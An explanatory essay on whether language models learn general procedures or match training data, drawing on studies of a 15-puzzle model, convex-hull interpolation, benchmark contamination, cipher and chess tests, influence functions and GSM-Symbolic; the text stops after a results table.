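# Do language models generalise or merely interpolate? Testing whether a model has learned a procedure

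## What it would mean to interpolate, to memorise and to generalise

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers fit it to a very large body of text, and researchers have argued for years about what it learns from this. It may learn methods, such as a way of subtracting numbers, that work on new problems, or it may match each new problem to familiar text and adapt that text's answer. There is evidence for both views. By August 2026 OpenAI's models had solved ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as Gowers recounts in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), but most of the models in Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* recommended walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined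 the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*.

The same unevenness appears in a much smaller model, whose training data are simple enough to describe in full. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a language model only on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each training example was a line of symbols: sixteen for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. A conventional solving program, the "teacher", supplied a million such lines from random starting boards. The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the teacher's moves. It cannot have memorised those solutions, because the puzzle has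 more than ten trillion starting positions and the training examples covered only about 0.00001 percent of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move away from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right response was to stop at once. Nor was it wavering: it gave its initial wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent. The cause lies in the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will usually include none that easy. (Every training solution does pass through a board one move from solved, at its very end. What the model lacked was an example that started there.)

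This model has learned something that works on boards it never saw, but not a general method for solving the puzzle. What has it learned, and do large language models learn the same sort of thing?

### How training works

A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable constants, called parameters, start with random values. The training text is split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Bhatia's model was trained this way with a vocabulary of 17 symbols.

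Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. The model can use this text as scratch paper, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning models are language models with extra training in using a chain of thought well. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model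 evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), this training typically consists of fine-tuning on selected examples of worked reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on formal problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Memorising and generalising

Generalisation means correct performance on cases that were not in the training data, and memorisation means the rote storage of particular cases. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes the contrast more exact by comparing lengths. Let D be the training data, H a hypothesis about them, and L the number of bits it takes to write something down. The hypothesis offers real compression only if

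L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

that is, if the hypothesis plus whatever details it leaves open takes less room than a plain list of the data. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. The rule for adding column by column fits in a few lines and leaves nothing open. A system that memorises has only the table, which grows with every case it covers.

Compression is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient, because a model can compress its training data using a regularity that doesn't hold elsewhere. An image classifier that recognises an animal by its usual background has found a real regularity in its training photographs, but it fails when the animal appears somewhere else. A network can also combine memorisation and generalisation. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017, as Freeborn recounts, that networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, which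 requires memorisation because there is nothing else to learn, and that the same networks still generalise well when the labels are real. A model's capacity to memorise all its training data is therefore not evidence that it has done so.

### The convex hull

Sceptics often grant that a model handles new cases and reply that it merely interpolates between old ones. In its strict sense the word belongs to geometry. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, sets out the standard definition. A convex combination of the training points x₁, x₂, … is a weighted average of them,

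x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where every weight αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to 1.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, it is the segment between the outermost points, and on a plane, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. In the usual two-way division, interpolation is prediction for a point inside the hull, and extrapolation is prediction for any point outside it.

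The convex hull of the three training points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) is a triangle. The point (1, 1) lies inside it, since it equals half of (0, 0) plus a quarter of each of the other two. The point (3, 3) lies outside, since it would need weights of three quarters on both (4, 0) and (0, 4), which already sum to more than 1.

The definition seems to make the dispute measurable. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) made the measurement in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and concluded that interpolation almost never happens for data with more than about 100 dimensions. A dimension here is one of the numbers that describe a data point; a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. A point falls outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in at least one direction, and in high dimensions there are a great many directions in which it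 could. Volume is also concentrated near the edge. The outer 5 percent of a disc's radius holds about 10 percent of its area, but in a 100-dimensional ball it holds more than 99 percent of the volume (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), so nearly all points sit close to the edge, where the hull of a finite sample does not reach.

To address how many training points would make interpolation likely, Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem about N points that fall uniformly at random in a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull goes to 1 as d grows if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points.

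That figure is much too low. The 1988 theorem is about whether all N points are corners of their own hull. While they are, a new point will almost surely lie outside the hull of the others, so half of the statement holds. But once N passes the threshold, it follows only that some point has probably landed inside the hull of the others, not that the next one will. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out the requirement for a new point. When d is large, it takes roughly (d/2x)^(d/2) samples for a new point to have a chance of e^(−x) of landing inside the hull. With d = 100 and x = 1, a 37 percent chance takes 50⁵⁰, or about 10⁸⁵, samples. The correction strengthens the conclusion that Balestriero and colleagues drew.

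They also tested collections of real images, which do not spread evenly through a ball. When they picked 10 of the 512 activations in an internal layer of a trained image classifier at random, between 90 and 95 percent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 activations, the share dropped to 14 percent for handwritten digits and to 1 percent or less for two collections of photographs. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) used all 64 activations of a late layer in another classifier and found every test image outside the hull. Yousefzadeh also measured how far outside the images were in terms of their pixels and found the distances moderate, with the most distant photograph about a quarter of the hull's diameter away. This is a much smaller departure from the training data than an image of an unrelated subject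 would be, such as a tumour shown to a classifier of shoes.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that these tests count the wrong dimensions. The last hidden layer of the networks in this study had 128 activations, but these did not vary independently. To find out how many numbers are needed to represent them, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the activations into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. The classifiers worked about as well on activations rebuilt from eight numbers, and in some cases four, as on the originals. Nearly all test points lay inside the hull in spaces of two to eight dimensions, and about half did in sixteen.

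A clock face shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the training points are the twelve hour marks on the rim, and the new point is on the rim halfway between one and two. The new point lies between its neighbours if each point is described by its angle, so predicting for it is interpolation. But it lies outside the twelve-sided polygon formed by the marks if each point is described by its horizontal and vertical position, so predicting for it is extrapolation. The point and the model are the same in both cases. Freeborn also judges that both accounts are probably right. The measurements are consistent too, since most test points fall inside the region enclosed by the training points when few dimensions are counted and outside it when many are. The dispute is over which dimensions to count.

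The strict definition cannot separate a language model's successes from its failures, because it gives the same answer for both. Bhatia's puzzle shows why. Each board can be written as a list of sixteen numbers. Every board has the same sixteen numbers in a different order, so the sum of their squares never changes, which puts all the boards on one sphere. No point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it. Every board missing from the training data therefore lies outside the hull, including both the thousands that the model solved and the one-move board that it failed. The same is true of text in a common coding, where each position in a passage has one slot per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token that occurs and 0 in the rest. Every new passage then lies outside the hull of all other passages of its length.

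Bonnasse-Gahot also found, more usefully, that in the sixteen-dimensional case, distance to the nearest training point predicted whether a classifier would be right more reliably than membership of the hull did. The classifiers were small networks that sorted digits and photographs, so the result may not apply to language models. But closeness to training examples is near to what most people mean when they say a model "only interpolates". Loosely, they mean that it blends nearby training examples, much as one might call a new kind of music a cross between two existing genres (Ord's example).

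The loose sense of "interpolate" doesn't specify what makes two examples "nearby". Two arithmetic problems can differ by one word and need opposite operations, while two with no words in common can be solved by the same method. Unless we specify which kind of similarity we mean, almost any correct answer can be described as a blend of some examples, so the claim that a model merely interpolates can't be refuted.

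### Procedures, heuristics and surface matching

Differences in how a model gets an answer are easier to test. A procedure is a method that gives the right answer to every problem in a class, whatever the names, numbers or wording. Surface matching means answering from a problem's wording, or its similarity to training text, without using the facts that determine the answer. Heuristics, which fall between the two, are rules that give the right answer to only some problems in a class.

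A well-known heuristic for subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in each column. It correctly gives 24 for 58 − 34, but gives 22 instead of 18 for 52 − 34. In two-digit problems it fails exactly when the units column requires borrowing, and 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits do not. A pupil who uses this rule has not memorised the answers, does not rely on the wording of the problems, and can apply the rule to numbers they have never seen. An examiner who set only problems without borrowing would give the pupil full marks and wrongly conclude that they could subtract.

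Suppose a model correctly answers the question "Ana has 52 marbles and gives 34 to Ben. How many does she have left?" If it has a procedure for such problems, several other things should also be true.

- Irrelevant changes should leave the answer alone. With stamps for marbles, other names, or a remark that Ben's sister is six, it should still be 18.
- Relevant changes should alter it. If Ana gets 34 marbles from Ben, the answer should become 86, however familiar the original wording may be.
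- The method should combine with others. A model that can subtract and can convert minutes to hours should manage a problem that needs both, even if no training text put the two together.
- It should extend to longer cases, such as numbers of forty digits or a chain of twelve exchanges, as long as the model has room to work.
- Intermediate results should exist somewhere. If the model subtracts by borrowing, its activations or its chain of thought must record the borrowed ten, and an experimenter who erases that record should see the answer change from 18 to 28.

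No single item on the list is enough. A model that answers 18 to anything resembling the marble problem will pass every test of irrelevant changes and fail only when a change should alter the answer. The prediction about internal states also depends on a guess about which procedure the model uses, which may not be the one taught in schools. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for treating any departure from the human way of solving a problem as proof that a model's solution lacks generality. A strange method of adding that works for all numbers is still a procedure for addition. Similarly, failing to find the borrowed ten is evidence that the model doesn't borrow, but it may still use another procedure.

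These distinctions are matters of degree, and the degree depends on the class of problems. Bhatia's model learned something that is very nearly a procedure for well-scrambled boards but is a heuristic, though one with enormous coverage, for all solvable boards. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems in general have a "fractured" understanding, made up of fragments that are each reliable locally but are not united by a small set of principles. One model may well subtract by a procedure and answer questions about car washes by surface matching. It may even do a single task in two ways at once. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small networks trained to add, in which a general algorithm can exist alongside a more limited or approximate one. So a result on one task is weak evidence about another, and whether a model generalises can only be answered for a specified task.

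### Competence and performance

People who know long division still make mistakes, such as dropping a digit or misreading their own handwriting, and nobody concludes that they never learned the method. Linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, deal with such cases by separating competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf propose a version of this distinction for language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or a student who knows the material does badly because of anxiety.

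A test can hide a language model's competence by demanding a skill other than the one under study. For example, models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is grammatical than when a researcher compares the probabilities they give to the two sentences. Models may also miscount the letters in "strawberry" because, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out, they may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. Comparisons with people can also understate what models can do. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

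A model may also have too little computation available for a task. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental network that can pass its activations through the same layers a chosen number of times. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something was too big. After a few passes the network favoured "jars", and after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", with no change to its parameters. Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) sometimes contain a working general method while leftover memorised answers still cause errors in their output.

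The distinction can be abused because a determined defender can attribute any failure to performance. *Deflating Deflationism* sensibly requires the performance explanation to be better than the simpler one, that the capability is absent. In practice, the defender has to name the obstacle and show that the answers improve without it. The pattern of errors also helps distinguish slips from a faulty rule. Slips are irregular and become rarer with more time or a second look, whereas a faulty rule produces the same predictable errors every time. For example, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will always answer 45 for 81 − 46.

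By that standard, the failure on the easy 15-puzzle looks like more than a slip. The one-move board came in the same format as the 3,000 others and needed a far shorter answer, and the model was nearly certain of its wrong moves. The cause could still be interference, in which the network has a method that works on every board but a habit of starting as if the tiles were well scrambled overrides it. But someone would have to find that method in the activations before we could credit the model with it.

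## Checking what the training data could have supplied

Bhatia could explain why a one-move board was unfamiliar to the puzzle model, because a single known program had produced all its training data. Hardly anyone knows a large language model's training data that well, so its correct answers are hard to interpret. If a model's answer is that Ana has 18 marbles left, it may have subtracted 34 from 52, or its training text may have included that exact question and its solution. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close equivalents, in the training data. Researchers normally avoid it by keeping test problems out of that data, but developers who train on much of the public internet cannot easily do so, since people post test problems online, discuss them and reword them.

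### How much a model can store

A model may simply have stored its training text and be looking the answers up, but its size limits how much it can store. Researchers measure this limit with random data, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the dataset grows, the amount stored rises to a ceiling. *How much can language models memorize?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, puts that ceiling at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. The figure depends on the set-up. *Physics of Language Models* gives 2 bits per parameter for facts such as the capital of a country, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 for small networks trained on random labels.

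At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. Its training text can run to six terabytes or more, which would be over a hundred times too large to store even after tenfold compression. So the model cannot have memorised all its training data, but it could easily have memorised the solutions to a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. A thousand solutions of 2,000 characters each take up about 16 million bits, less than a thousandth of the model's capacity.

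The ceiling does not rule out heuristics either, since a rule like "take the smaller digit from the larger" needs almost no capacity to store. According to the ICML paper, models memorise until they reach capacity, then store less about particular examples as they begin to generalise. But in that paper, "generalise" means capturing information about the process that produced the data, and a heuristic that usually works also captures some of that information.

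### Searching for copies

A model can store any benchmark, so the next step is to check whether the benchmark was in its training data. Developers usually search for strings of text that appear in both. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the data, as the Olmo 3 developers do. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the Olmo 3 data and found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. The copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and has since corrected the error.

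The copies of test questions in the training data made less difference than one might expect. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 18 to 28.4 percent during a training stage without copies, then to 32.9 percent during a later stage with them. The model still failed two thirds of the test, even though half of it was in the training data. Finding a copy therefore shows only that a model could have memorised the answer.

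String searches also miss semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but whose solutions are enough to solve it. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. Spiesberger and colleagues found training text with a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list, and it shares almost no wording with the benchmark's solution.

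To find such pairs, they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. They embedded a random 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages. For each test problem, they took 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether each match was a semantic duplicate of the problem. A stronger model then rechecked the flagged pairs.

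Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of 468 harder problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4 percent of the CodeForces problems, so a search that checked only the closest match would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and because the judge missed some duplicates that they had labelled by hand. But false alarms inflate the figures, and a single one is enough to count a problem as having a duplicate. If a judge wrongly flagged just 1.4 percent of pairs, independently, then checking 100 pairs per problem would flag about three quarters of the problems even if none had a real duplicate. On the hand-labelled pairs, the first judge's false-alarm rate was as high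 as 5.5 percent. The recheck should have removed many of these errors, but the CodeForces figure is still less certain than the MBPP figure, because about 40 percent of the close matches for MBPP were duplicates, far too many to be false alarms.

Standard filters caught few of the confirmed pairs. The best single filter caught 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together caught 10.9 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for MBPP. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, so some of the pairs that were easiest to detect had probably been removed. A developer's statement that it has "decontaminated" its training data is therefore weak evidence that the data contains no reworded problems.

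Finding a semantic duplicate in the training data shows that the problem was not new to the model, but it does not show whether the model learned a procedure or matched surface features. A student who learns to flatten lists from a worked example and then flattens a list in an exam has learned what the teacher intended. The definition of a semantic duplicate also covers training items that pose a more general problem than the test does, so a good textbook chapter could qualify.

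### What training on duplicates teaches

Spiesberger and colleagues approached that question by adding duplicates themselves. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" half), and tested it on the original problems from both. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, supplied worked answers for the training examples. They used only the 250 murder mysteries from one of the benchmarks, MuSR. A language model had written each mystery around a tree of facts about two suspects. To make semantic duplicates, they had new stories written around the same tree or a version of it with harmless changes.

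They also tested the model on a control benchmark, a different set of problems meant to require similar skills. If training raises scores on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalisation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For each benchmark, it uses the kind of semantic duplicate that helped most on the seen half.

| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
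|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

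Fine-tuning on exact copies of half the MBPP problems raised the score by 17 points on that half and 2 points on the other, which is close to plain memorisation. On the murder mysteries, the unseen half gained as much as the seen half, so the model must have learned something that the mysteries have in common. Fine-tuning on texts that were close to the mysteries but not duplicates barely changed the score, so similarity of topic does not explain the gain. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data.

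The controls were meant to test whether the model had learned to solve mysteries in general or only mysteries of this kind, but two of them are weak, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scores 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing gives 24, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice on logic puzzles to help with those. HumanEval is the best match because it also tests programming, and its score rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates. The evidence that the generalisation is shallow therefore comes from the two weaker controls. There is stronger evidence that training on reworded versions of some benchmark problems can raise the score on the rest, so holding out half of a benchmark does not guarantee a fair test.

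A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. About 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of matches for MBPP were duplicates, so roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given problem. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore put four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than the same models trained on a clean set. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from a decline in the clean model, which fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent between the fifth pass and the tenth. The duplication rate also came from elementary coding exercises rather than mysteries. The search had found no duplicates of the mysteries in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows how contamination at that rate could affect a score but doesn't show that it has affected any published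 score.

### Comparing common and rare versions of a task

Most leading developers keep their training data private, but researchers can estimate from public text which versions of a task are common. A model that has learned the procedure should do about equally well on common and rare versions of equal difficulty.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran this test with shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding a message means counting back by that number, and the method is the same for all 25 possible shifts. In a large collection of web text, the most common shifts were 1 (the obvious first example), 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (a convention on message boards). GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of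 13, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2 and under 3 percent with each of the remaining shifts. The prompt always gave the shift and an example. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 test words correctly, so spelling was not the obstacle.

GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Even on a common shift, it did better when the answer was a likely sentence (51 percent) than when it was an unlikely string of words (13 percent). A model that had learned a procedure could still do better on likely answers, just as a person decoding a smudged message guesses the unclear letters from context and does better if the message makes sense. The collapse in accuracy between a shift of 1 and a shift of 2 is much harder to explain if the model was using a general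 method.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the result did not fully carry over to reasoning models. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. When asked to form a word from the first letters of a list of words, o1 scored 100 percent, and with the second letters, a much rarer task, it scored 99.9 percent. GPT-4 had scored 76 and 3 percent. A model that has learned the procedure should score about equally on the common and rare tasks, as o1 did.

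Two perfect scores can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. With less likely sentences, it decoded a cipher that shifts letters by 13 better than one that shifts them by 12. It also wrote a longer chain of thought for the shift of 12, which is rarer, and its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 to 92 percent depending on how likely the answer was. This pattern fits a method that works on rare versions of a task but produces more errors on them, which is a less serious fault than having no method.

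### Unfamiliar chess positions

Familiarity can be measured more finely in chess, because databases record how often players have reached a position. A high score on chess puzzles means little by itself. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a model of 25 million parameters only on positions paired with their best moves, and it beat chess-trained language models more than a hundred times its size on two sets of puzzles. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the larger models' scores. The comparison shows that a model can do well on such puzzles without reading about chess, but not how either kind of model finds its moves.

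Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, varied the familiarity of the positions directly. They gave general-purpose models 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- familiar positions, which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
- nearby positions, which they reached by playing ten random moves for each side from the start, and which were absent from the database;
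- scattered positions, for which they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. With little or no reasoning allowed, the share of illegal moves rose steeply as positions became less familiar. For Gemini 3 Flash it was 0.2 percent in familiar positions, 8.2 percent in nearby ones and 51.6 percent in scattered ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 percent. Even when Pleiss and colleagues left out the illegal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better than random choice in scattered positions.

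Pleiss and colleagues base their case mainly on the illegal moves. Scattered positions may be harder to play well, but the same rules apply, so a model that has learned the rules should still follow them. This is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, the rules may be harder to apply in a scattered position. For instance, the side to move may be in check, which makes most moves illegal, and the study did not match the positions for the number of legal moves. Second, the count of illegal moves includes moves written in an invalid form, which made up 14.4 percent of Claude's answers and nearly half of its "illegal" moves, though the overall pattern also held in a second notation.

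The effect of reasoning can be interpreted in more than one way. The study scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, with illegal moves counting as 1,000. When GPT-5 moved from minimal to moderate reasoning, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 850 to 299 in scattered ones. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the ratio between the scattered and familiar losses grew from 16 to 25, and suggest that a chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation. But the difference between those losses shrank from about 800 to under 300, which looks more like the model applying a method that takes reasoning to carry out. An average loss of 299 is still about the value of a knight or a bishop per move, so if GPT-5 had such a method in 2025, it was a poor one. The study did not test human players on the same boards, and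 it tested Gemini and Claude only at their lowest reasoning settings.

### Tracing an answer to documents

Searches and frequency tests establish what a model could have drawn on. To find out what it did draw on, one would remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. The influence of document x on an answer is

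I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the other terms work as follows, from right to left.

- L(x, θ) is the loss on the document, a number that is high when the model predicts its text badly. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows little movement in directions where the rest of the data hold the parameters firmly, and more where they do not. So −H⁻¹∇L is the estimated shift in the parameters if document x counted slightly more in training.
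- f(θ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, and ∇f converts the shift in the parameters into a change in that quantity.

A positive score means that more weight on the document would make the answer more probable. The simplest case is a model whose one parameter, θ, is the average of a list of numbers, with a loss of ½(x − θ)² for each number x. Then H is 1 and the shift is x − θ. If the average is 4, an entry of 10 gives an upward shift of 6, and an entry of 4 gives no shift.

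Ruis, Mozes and colleagues were the first to apply this method to reasoning on a large scale, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on each model's answers to 80 questions. Half the questions were about facts, such as the height of Mount Everest, and half were simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

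A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that had different numbers. For most factual questions, a document's influence on one did not predict its influence on another. Some of the correlation among slope problems came from the formatting of the answers, but the correlation mostly vanished for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones and required no reasoning. A model could also have learned a method from the influential documents. For each of the 20 slope problems, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included an explanation of how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x.

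Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, they found answers to 55 percent of the factual questions and 7.4 percent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. This contrast is informative only if the mathematical answers were somewhere in the 5 million documents. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the collection, they found individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums outside the top 500, but a full answer for only one. For the slopes and equations, they found only three steps. The missing answers are therefore decent evidence against retrieval for the sums but weak evidence for the rest, where the case against retrieval depends on the correlations and the explanatory documents.

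The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data, so if the models relied on a few rare documents for their mathematics, the sample could easily have missed them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were plainly relevant, but they cannot rule it out. They also approximated the Hessian, which is far too large to compute exactly, and ignored the data used for fine-tuning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) extends the method to fine-tuning data for harder mathematics and programming, and scores influence down to single tokens such as "wait".

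A more basic doubt is whether high-scoring documents are responsible for an answer at all. Ruis and colleagues checked this on their smaller model by removing the most influential examples from a fine-tuning set and retraining, which lowered accuracy more than removing random examples did. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method on pretraining data, using much smaller models. They removed every sentence that showed a certain grammatical pattern or linked two entities in a fact, trained a second model without those sentences, and kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered for those items, so a good influence score should rank those sentences near the top.

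On average, the attribution method found relevant training sentences, but its results were uneven. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the relevant pattern. For facts, the share was at most 35 percent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact named only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France. This is partly because the method's formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop well before that. It is also unclear whether the method beats a plain keyword search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which tests attribution on invented facts so that only known documents can be the source, notes that earlier comparisons gave conflicting results.

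A method that misses many of the sentences that taught a model a fact may also miss a page that supplied the answer to a sum. The absence of such pages from the top 500 in Ruis and colleagues' study is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems. Their correlations between problems of the same type are less affected, because they use the scores of all 5 million documents and do not depend on the right page ranking highest.

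## Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details

Tracing an answer back to the training data requires access to the data and is unreliable even then. A researcher without access can instead test the model on new versions of a problem. A perturbation is a controlled change to a problem that leaves the correct method the same, so it should have little effect on the accuracy of a model that has learned the procedure.

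Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. To make a template, a researcher replaces the name, the fruit and the two numbers with blanks. If x is the number picked on Friday and y the number picked on Saturday, the answer is always 3x + y. Filling the blanks differently gives a variant, such as one in which Mei picks 31 plums on Friday and 45 on Saturday, and the answer is 138.

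The researcher can also add a clause. If Oliver gives half his kiwis away, the answer becomes 95. This is not strictly a perturbation, because the extra step makes the problem harder. (The template also needs a condition that x and y are both even or both odd, or some variants will have fractional answers.) Adding that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average is a perturbation, because small kiwis still count and the answer is still 190.

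### GSM-Symbolic

In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues published *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of this kind. They started with 100 test problems from GSM8K, a public benchmark of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned each problem into a template and filled it in 50 ways, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions. They checked ten variants of each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right. The 25 models were mostly small open ones, along with four from OpenAI. Every prompt began with eight worked examples and included an instruction to think step by step.

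The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
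| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

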